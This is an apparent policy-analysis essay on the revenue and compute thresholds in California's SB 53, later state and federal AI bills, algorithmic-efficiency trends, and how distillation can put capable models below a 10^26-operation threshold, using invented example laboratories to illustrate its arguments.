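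The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives two reasons for the change. The first is to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The second is that Bommasani and colleagues judged compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover, best used as an easily applied first screen. The second reason doesn't really support the amendment. A first screen is useful if someone then looks more closely at the models it catches, and a company's revenue provides no further information about its model. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against general measures of company size, such as the one the committee added.

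The committee credited the $100 million figure to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nine days before the hearing, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic had suggested exempting small developers and given two example thresholds: around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual spending on research and development or capital. Only the revenue figure went into the bill. The spending threshold would have covered a company like Halden if it spent its $3 billion quickly enough.

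The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that the threshold of 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers", who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. If that finding was right, start-ups in need of protection were already outside the bill, and the revenue condition added little. The statute correctly uses a total number of operations, but the committee's staff analysis at one point describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would take about a hundred billion chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each.

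Amendments on September 5 raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for its September hearing, this was one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Others removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The September version also created the two groups of developers. Under the July version, a developer with a frontier model and $20 million in revenue would have had no duties. The September version gave it the basic duties and moved a developer with $300 million from the full set to the basic set. The committee explained that better-resourced companies should carry the stricter obligations and that every frontier developer should remain subject to a minimum. The September design is better because a mistake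 about revenue now deprives the public of some information rather than all of it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, wrote jointly that it should address the risk of a model and not the size of its developer. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues on DeepSeek in support, but overstated their case by writing that the bill covered only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue. That was true only of the heavier duties, since smaller developers still had the basic ones. The groups' motives may have been mixed, because larger companies would rather not carry a burden alone, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

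Anthropic supported the bill and defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". That may be true of small companies in general, but the revenue condition matters only for companies that have already trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The likelihood that an average small company would do so is therefore irrelevant.

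The legislature seems to have known about the gap. It says in one finding of the final act that it aims to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledges in another that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. Neither finding covers a small company at the frontier today, where the revenue condition does the most harm.

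### Later laws built on the same number

New York and Illinois quickly adopted California's definition. New York's amended RAISE Act copied the whole test, including the rule on affiliates. So did Illinois's SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely mirroring the California and New York laws.

The New York and Illinois texts keep the same number but attach more duties to it. The New York State Senate's text requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of running the new state office, and penalties for repeated violations rise to $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires large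 frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This duty starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later.

California removed audits from its bill in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Illinois then used that threshold to determine which developers must be audited, although California's legislators had chosen it for a law about publishing documents. This makes leaving out a near-frontier developer a more serious error.

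U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presents it as raising the leading state laws to national standards. The draft kept the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers and added a lower one. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue in the prior year to count as a frontier developer at all.

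Under that draft, Halden would have had no federal duties as a frontier developer. It might have had no state duties either, because the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In SB 53, California's basic duties limit the damage from the revenue test, but the draft adopted the test without those duties.

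Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), moved away from the California test. As of July, it defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months. Developers check these totals on the first day of every month, and one that newly qualifies has 90 days to publish its safety plan. The monthly check removes most of the delay in Pell's case, although Halden would still escape the heavier duties because it has no revenue.

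### What revenue measures

Revenue is useful to a regulator because every company tracks it for tax and accounting, and an auditor can check it without knowing anything about machine learning. It is also the only indicator in the act that measures something about the company after training ends.

Revenue is a mediocre measure of ability to pay. Halden has no revenue and could pay for compliance many times over, while a company with $600 million in revenue might be losing twice that amount. More basically, anyone who can buy 10^26 operations of computing can probably also pay a few people to write a safety plan. A run of that size costs about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and $162 million if the chips work at DeepSeek-V3's rate and rent for $2 an hour. The argument for sparing start-ups is stronger for an audit, which could delay a product, than for publishing documents. That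 argument will also grow stronger as the price of 10^26 operations falls and smaller companies cross the compute threshold.

Revenue is a somewhat better guide to how many people depend on a developer's models, since customers usually pay for what they use. But a company that lets anyone download its model for free can reach millions of people and earn nothing from them. Revenue can also overstate how many people depend on a model, as it does for Orrin, which earns $40 billion from customers who never use its model.

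Revenue does not measure capability. Even if Halden and Pell had trained identical models with identical chips, from 2028 only Pell would have to assess its model's dangers under a published plan and summarize the results. Commercial success might still be a rough sign of quality, because customers pay more for better models, but it comes only after customers have found the model. A developer's best model may also be unreleased and earn no revenue yet.

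### Whose revenue, and how much of it

SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including any from selling insurance. The compute threshold excludes most insurers, because few train models with 10^26 operations, but it does not exclude Orrin.

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a test that would correct this. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Orrin, which has no AI revenue, would no longer be covered unless its research spending passed that threshold. Halden would be covered if its research spending did. But AI revenue is hard to measure because companies rarely sell AI by itself. If an office-software company adds a chatbot to a subscription and raises the price from $20 to $25, its AI revenue could be the extra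 $5, some larger share of the $25, or nothing if it calls the increase an adjustment for inflation. Using total revenue avoids that dispute, which is a good reason for a state with a small enforcement staff to prefer it.

The July version of SB 53 counted only the developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have avoided the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The rule on affiliates prevented this, but it depends on the word "control", which the act leaves undefined. A cloud company that owns 60 percent of a laboratory clearly controls it, but it is unclear whether one that owns 40 percent, supplies all the laboratory's chips and resells its models does too. Laboratories that want to stay below the threshold have a reason to prefer several large minority investors to one majority owner.

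The rule can also combine the revenue of companies in unrelated businesses. If an investment fund controls both a small AI laboratory and a supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer because of the supermarket chain's sales. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, but California's act has no such exemption.

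Whether a developer counts as large can also depend on how its affiliates' revenue is added up. Suppose a laboratory sells $300 million in services to its parent company, which has $400 million in sales to outside customers. A simple sum gives $700 million, which would make the laboratory a large developer. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business, leave out sales within the group and give $400 million, which would not. The act's wording, that the developer and its affiliates "collectively" had the revenue, fits either method.

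The choice between gross and net accounting can produce a similar split. For example, a developer might sell its model through a cloud company that collects $700 million from customers, keeps $210 million and passes on $490 million. Under American accounting rules, the developer reports the full $700 million if it controls the service until the customer receives it, and otherwise reports only its $490 million share. The larger figure makes it a large frontier developer, while the smaller one leaves it just below the threshold. These contracts are complicated enough that two honest accountants could disagree. The act's reference to "gross" revenue may favor the larger figure, but a developer could reasonably answer that it is using the revenue in its audited accounts.

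These ambiguities matter only for developers with revenue near $500 million, but such a developer first decides for itself whether it meets the threshold, and if it concludes that it doesn't, it has nothing to file in California. A drafter could settle most of these ambiguities with one sentence that refers to consolidated revenue under generally accepted accounting principles and defines control by a percentage of votes. It could also adjust the $500 million for inflation, as SB 1047 did with its dollar figures. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money.

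### Do size cut-offs keep companies small?

Economists have a different complaint about size thresholds. If crossing one is costly, some companies will stop growing just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws start to apply at 50 employees. A company that size must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter rules on mass layoffs.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had too many firms just below 50 employees and too few at 50 and above. The economists fitted a model to this pattern in which better managers run larger firms. In the model, firms that would have slightly more than 50 employees without the rules stay at 49 to avoid them, while much more productive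 firms accept the cost and hire somewhat fewer people than they otherwise would. The economists could then estimate the cost of the rules from the size of the bulge below 50 and of the shortfall above it.

They estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor and that the economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP. The loss would have been 1.3 percent if wages had been free to fall in response. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

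The same mechanism applies to AI companies in principle, but the effect is almost certainly smaller. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of every additional dollar of revenue, and the heavier duties would cost it $5 million a year. It gains by holding its revenue at $500 million only if it would otherwise earn less than $525 million, because above that the lost profit exceeds the cost of the duties. If its sales triple every year, as Pell's do, it passes through that range in about sixteen days, which is too short a time for turning customers away to make sense. A developer growing by 5 percent a year would spend a full year in the range and might be tempted to hold its revenue down, but a company growing that slowly in this industry may well have fallen behind the frontier.

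The temptation grows with the cost of compliance. If audits, fees and staff raised that cost to $20 million, the range would extend to $600 million, and even Pell would need two months to cross it.

An AI company can often stay below $500 million without giving up any business, whereas a French firm that wants to stay at 49 employees has to forgo hiring. The AI company can book sales through a cloud partner at their net value, start a large contract in January instead of December, or keep an investor's stake short of control. These moves do little damage to the economy, so they would barely show up in a study like the French one. They are worse for the regulator than slow growth, because the company's models are as capable and as widely used as before and only the reported figure has changed. There are also too few frontier developers to show a statistical bulge below the threshold, and outsiders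 will probably never be able to measure how common such avoidance is.

Defenders of the threshold can reasonably reply that much of the compliance work is the same for a company of any size, so applying every duty to every frontier developer would burden the smallest most. Having two groups also makes the increase in duties at $500 million in revenue smaller, since a developer will have been reporting incidents and publishing basic facts long before it reaches that level. Anthropic told the legislature that the act would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow, and if so, the act adds little to their costs.

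It is less clear whether the threshold protects start-ups in practice. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED's reporter answered that a handful of promising ones arguably could reach that level, now that a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars in capital. If Fernandez is right, the heavier duties will rarely apply to start-ups. But a start-up can still train a near-frontier model with investors' money, and the revenue test will exempt it from those duties as long as its revenue stays below the threshold.

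## How algorithmic efficiency and growing budgets shift a fixed compute line

The 10^26 operations threshold in the California test goes out of date much faster than the $500 million threshold, which inflation slowly erodes. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations come to match earlier models that needed more. Developers also spend more on computing every year, so a training run of 10^26 operations goes from being the largest in the world to being fairly common. A legislature would have to lower the threshold to correct for better methods but raise it to correct for bigger budgets.

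### Measuring efficiency

Researchers compare old and new methods by converting training runs to effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

where C is the training compute and A is an efficiency factor, set to 1 for the methods of some base year. If A is 4, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations produces as good a model as 10^26 operations would have with the base year's methods. Whenever A doubles, the number of operations needed for a fixed level of performance halves.

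One way to estimate A is to compare published models of different ages. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) did this for image-recognition models. It related each model's performance to the year and to the logarithm of its training compute, then estimated how long better methods take to bring the same improvement as doubling the compute. For example, if a year of better methods adds 0.40 to a score and a doubling of compute adds 0.30, nine months of better methods improve the score as much as one doubling. The paper's estimate was 8.95 months.

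The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance chosen. Hernandez and Brown had earlier tracked how many operations it took to match AlexNet, an image model from 2012. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* notes that this is a low bar, which tends to give a slower rate of progress than a high one. This is a problem for a legislature, which worries about one dangerous level of capability and has no reason to think that the compute needed to reach it falls at the average rate.

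Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the idea to language models. They started from a scaling law that treats parameters and data separately:

L = E + a / (P_eff)^p + b / (D_eff)^d

As before, L is the loss, E is its irreducible part, and a, b, p and d are positive constants. P_eff and D_eff are "effective" parameters and data, meaning the real quantities multiplied by factors that grow at a steady yearly rate. These two growth rates summarize a decade of inventions, and the researchers choose them so that the formula best fits the losses of past models. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months because of better methods, effective compute would double every eight months.

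The median estimate was that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from better reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

### Time or scale

Developers can also measure improvements one at a time. They train a model with modern methods, then remove a single improvement and see how much more compute training needs to reach the same performance. If it needs 20 percent more, the improvement reduces the compute required by a factor of 1.2. Ten improvements of that size would together reduce it by a factor of about 6, if their effects don't overlap.

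Such experiments are too expensive to run on large models, so they may understate an improvement if it helps large models more than small ones. Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at 10^20 operations, but that each tenfold increase in compute improves the new method as much as a sixteenfold increase improves the old one. The new method is then about 2.5 times as efficient at 10^22 operations and about ten times as efficient at 10^25. A university group testing at 10^22 would miss most of the benefit.

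*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used theory and experiments to break past algorithmic progress into individual innovations, and found that two of them could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which process many tokens at once. The other was the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been building models with too many parameters for the amount of data they used. Both innovations help more as compute grows.

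Over the same years, the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Because newer models were also bigger, it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of scale in a statistical fit to past models. Some of what looks like steady discoveries may be a few discoveries whose benefits grew as budgets rose.

This is a reason for anyone drafting a threshold to distrust the eight-month figure as a forecast of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability will fall. If most past gains came from two changes that leading developers have already made, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations with today's methods may not keep falling at the old rate. It might drop suddenly when somebody finds another change of that importance, and fall only slowly in between. But the case that these two changes produced most of the gains rests partly on extrapolating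 from smaller experiments to larger runs, so drafters should not assume that the old rate is over and should plan for both a fast and a slow decline.

### A fixed capability gets cheaper

If a capability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement halves every T months, then after t months it needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t / T)

operations. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the possible halving times give very different results.

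| Halving time | Operations needed in two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (low end of Ho and colleagues' interval) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14.3 months (high end of the interval) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| 16 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 years and 5 months |

The two ends of Ho and colleagues' interval differ by a factor of more than twelve after two years, so no legislature could write a schedule of future threshold reductions into a statute and expect it to stay accurate.

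If a dangerous capability requires exactly 10^26 operations today, any improvement in methods lets a developer reach it without crossing a threshold set at that level. More developers can also reach it as the cost falls. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies a cost of about $9 million for an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25 operations, even if chips don't get any cheaper. A threshold that starts at 10^25 would postpone the problem by a little over two years if the compute required halves every 8 months, and by more than four years if it halves every 16 months.

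### More models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. They start from the total compute the world devotes to AI and divide it among models of different sizes.

The projection of total compute combines two estimates of annual growth, 6.3-fold from past training runs and 3.4-fold from a study of chip supply and data centers. The lower estimate gets three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year, though the researchers admit that this weighting is subjective. The projection also assumes that training released models takes 40 percent of total compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models, experiments and other uses.

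In most of the simulations, the largest model of each year gets between 5 and 50 percent of that year's training compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90 percent, and each smaller size class gets about a tenth as much as the class above. In 2023, for example, all the models in the data used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 operations. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest, used 5 × 10^25, and models from a tenth of its size up to its full size together used 1.22 × 10^26. For each future year, the simulation draws models at random in every size class until they use up that class's compute, and it repeats this process 1,000 times.

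The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released up to the end of the year, while the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
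| Above 10^27 operations | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. This is limited support, because they had set the method's main assumptions using data that included those years. The 2024 result is a somewhat better test. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 operations by the end of that year and Epoch AI counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had entered the size of the year's largest model by hand.

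In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26, in line with the forecasts for the end of that year. The late 2026 forecast can be roughly checked for the largest models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published in December, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, which fits a forecast of about two models above that level. Epoch AI's database runs some months behind releases, so a complete count for 2026 won't be available until 2027.

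The forecasts are for numbers of models, while the American state laws apply to developers. If developers averaged five models each above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, the 81 models would belong to only about 16 developers. The database also leaves out models that don't meet its criteria for notability, such as high cost or wide use, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high, though less so for the largest models. The database covers only released models, whereas California's duties can begin when training does.

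Even so, a growing number of the models above 10^26 operations will be far from the frontier. Suppose a legislature set its threshold at 10^26 in 2026 and wanted to keep it at the same distance from the largest run. If the largest runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.7 × 10^27 by 2028. Growth may be slower, since the increase from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 in 2023 to 10^27 in 2026 is about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate the threshold would have to rise to 7 × 10^26. But to keep covering models as capable as those that 10^26 operations produced in 2026, the threshold would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 by 2028 if the compute needed for that capability halves every eight months. The threshold that tracks the largest runs would then be 60 to 130 times the one that tracks capability.

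The drafter has to choose between Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier", one moving and one fixed, because a compromise would not achieve the aim of either. Leaving the compute threshold at 10^26 would cover developers well behind the frontier and still miss some who can match the models of 2026.

### Do the largest runs stay the most capable?

When researchers publish a better method, the leading developers can use it too. If everyone becomes eight times as efficient, developers rank the same by effective compute as by training compute, and the largest runs still produce the best models. This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency gains make compute thresholds useless. The reply is stronger given the finding that the most important innovations help more at larger scale, because the developers with the biggest budgets then gain the most.

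If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and the operations needed for a fixed capability halve every eight months, effective compute at the frontier grows almost twelvefold a year. A developer that uses the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute is then about 11 months behind the leader. If budgets grow 2.7-fold a year and the halving time is 16 months, it is about 18 months behind. To stay within the yardstick's one year, a developer using the leader's methods therefore needs about a tenth of the leader's compute, or somewhat more.

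If the leading models of late 2026 used about 10^27 operations, the states' threshold of 10^26 is currently about right for identifying near-frontier developers, though mostly by luck. No model had reached it in 2023, and by 2028 it may include developers two years behind the frontier.

The arithmetic holds only if developers use equally good methods, and often they don't, because companies keep their best ones secret. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations would need methods more than twelve times as efficient as the leader's to match a run of 10^27, but only 25 percent more efficient than a covered competitor's to match a run of 10^26. Differences in methods are therefore unlikely to put a small developer ahead of everyone else, but they can easily cause the threshold to misclassify developers close to it.

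The reply also does not help a law aimed at a fixed danger. Smaller developers do take time to catch up, however, and governments and companies can use that delay to improve their defenses. A developer whose budget stays at a tenth of what the leader spends today will need about 27 months to reach the leader's present capability if the compute required halves every 8 months, and about 53 months if it halves every 16.

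### A line that follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the frontier. A regulator could find out how many operations were used to train the largest model so far and, for the next three months, apply the duties to every new model that uses at least a tenth as many. If the largest model had used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. By the arithmetic above, a factor of ten also roughly matches the one-year limit in the yardstick.

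The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with no upward trend through 2028. The count is 6 to 8 within a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about thirty. The forecasters suggest that a steady number might suit an agency with limited staff. The 81 models above 10^26 operations accumulate over several years, so comparing that total with these annual counts exaggerates the difference. For 2028 alone, the medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 operations and 15 within a factor of ten of the largest.

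The count stays steady almost entirely because of the assumptions. If the largest model takes 20 percent of all training compute, and the average model within a factor of ten of it is 30 percent as big, then that average model takes 6 percent of the total. If the models in this group together take 90 percent, there is room for 15 of them, however large the total becomes. The number will rise if more companies start training models close to the largest in size. The actual count went from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023, and the forecast interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35.

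A rising threshold would also fix a defect in SB 53, under which a company never stops being a frontier developer. Developers who fall behind could lose that status, provided that only their recent models counted.

One unusual training run could upset such a rule. If four developers have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a fifth then trains one with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and the four smaller developers' next models are exempt if they use the same amount of compute. If the huge run produces a model far ahead of the others, these exemptions are correct by the yardstick. If its model disappoints, the other four are still near-frontier and the rule produces four false exclusions. The threshold would not come down again either, because the failed run would still be the largest ever. A regulator could lessen the problem by basing the threshold on the third-largest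 run or the average of the top five.

The regulator would also need to know the size of the biggest runs, which developers often keep secret. It would have to collect the totals confidentially and require a single counting method, because different methods can give totals for the same run that differ by more than a factor of two. Under a relative threshold, a counting mistake by the leading developer changes the threshold for all the others, whereas a mistake under a fixed threshold affects only the developer that made it.

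Planning is also harder, because training a model may take more than three months and a company could begin below the threshold and finish above it, or the reverse. Fixing each model's threshold on the day its training begins would solve this.

For a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, a relative threshold works less well than a fixed one because it rises with budgets while the number of operations needed for the dangerous capability falls. The gap between the two therefore widens faster than it would if the threshold stayed fixed.

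### The dispute over 10^25 in Anthropic's draft bill

This became a dispute in Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft, last edited on September 29, had a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

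Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the framework's rules should apply only where a model meets the compute threshold and its developer meets a threshold of either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the bill's compute threshold on October 17. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he argued that the costs would fall on smaller firms and independent developers, while companies with more money could easily absorb them, according to EconoTimes.

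Sacks has a point about the compute threshold by itself. If leading models use 10^27 operations, a developer using 10^25 has a hundredth of that compute and, by the arithmetic above, is about two to three years behind unless its methods are unusually good. Most developers that crossed only this threshold would be false inclusions. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, more than three times as many as will exceed 10^26.

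But the second condition would protect the small firms he is worried about. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $20 million and spends $100 million on research meets neither the revenue test nor the spending test. The companies most likely to be wrongly included are large ones, such as a software firm that earns $600 million from AI features and trains its own mid-sized model to run them. Their number could grow every year as AI spreads through ordinary software and 10^25 operations get cheaper, so his objection is strongest as a claim about what will happen "eventually". Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" would be an exaggeration, because many companies there are too small to meet either test.

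The best argument for a 10^25 threshold is that training methods will improve. Anthropic says in the framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. A low threshold gives the law some time before better methods make it obsolete. But the compute condition then excludes few companies that train large general-purpose models, so the financial conditions determine almost entirely which of them the law covers.

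The wording of the money condition therefore matters more than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the draft would override state frontier AI laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Halden Research, the invented laboratory with no sales, would then lose its basic state duties, and only the framework's spending test could bring it under the federal rules. If the framework tested only revenue, Halden would have no duties as a frontier developer, even though its model took forty times as many operations as the threshold Sacks considers too low.

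## Distilled and modified models

A developer can also produce a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations by starting from an existing one. It can train a new model on the existing model's answers (distillation) or continue training a copy of the existing model's parameters (fine-tuning). Either way, much of the computing happened earlier, often at another company, and a law has to specify whether those operations count towards the new model's total.

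### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a strong model called the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many prompts, records its output, and adjusts the student's parameters until the student responds in much the same way. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, who wanted to replace a slow group of models with a single one. They saw a weakness in ordinary training, which treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

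Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is", and the next word is "Canberra". Ordinary training shows the student only that word. A teacher might give 90 percent probability to "Canberra", 8 percent to "Sydney" and almost none to "banana", so a student that sees these probabilities also learns that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than banana. A common measure of the student's error on one token is

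loss = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i, qᵢ is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely.

Developers can do this with their own models and with models that anyone can download. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't reveal the probabilities this method needs. Outsiders therefore collect the model's written answers and train on those, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Most of what people now call distillation works this way. The training step is the same as in any fine-tuning on text. It counts as distillation only because the text comes from another model, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records isn't distilling.

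Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce its output, and training the student. Laws typically count only the student's training. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

### What students learn and what they miss

DeepSeek published a well-known experiment on reasoning models in January 2025. It used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and then fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the examples at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. For the student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through them takes

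6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, some 5,000 times as many as the student's pass. That pass costs about $1,100 on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
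|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91 percent of its teacher's AIME score and 87 percent of its teacher's GPQA score. The smallest still did well on MATH, but on GPQA it scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A reader who saw only the MATH scores would think distillation had made the teacher's compute almost irrelevant.

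The compute saving is also smaller if one includes Alibaba's pre-training of the Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the student with 32 billion parameters comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as R1's total. Pre-training the student with 7 billion parameters took about a fifth of R1's total. Distillation let DeepSeek skip reinforcement learning on these models, but it still depended on Alibaba's pre-training.

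DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, and the distilled model beat it on every benchmark. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that distillation is cheap and effective for small models, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the compute used for reinforcement learning and for further distillation. Both started from a student of 8 billion parameters that had already trained on larger models' answers and scored 55.0 percent on AIME. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and raised the score to 67.6 percent. Further distillation, in which the student wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger Qwen3 model's probabilities for each token, took 1,800 chip-hours and raised the score to 74.4 percent.

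A student can even overtake its teacher on a narrow task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a model of 8 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. It solved 64.5 percent of them on the first try. A student with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be useless for most other work, eventually did better when trained with the paper's new method. With standard distillation, the student's score collapsed midway through training and never caught up with the teacher's.

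Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of abilities. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Distillation also depends on access to a good teacher, and the leading companies can withhold their best models.

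Even a several-fold saving in compute can put a developer below the 10^26 threshold. A developer using the leader's methods needs about a tenth of the leader's compute to stay within a year of the leader, or 10^26 operations if the leader used 10^27. If distillation cuts that to a third, about 3 × 10^25 operations are enough. The developer would then be near the frontier but outside the California and New York laws, which is a false exclusion.

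### Distillation between rival companies

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say these companies collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide their customers' identities. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

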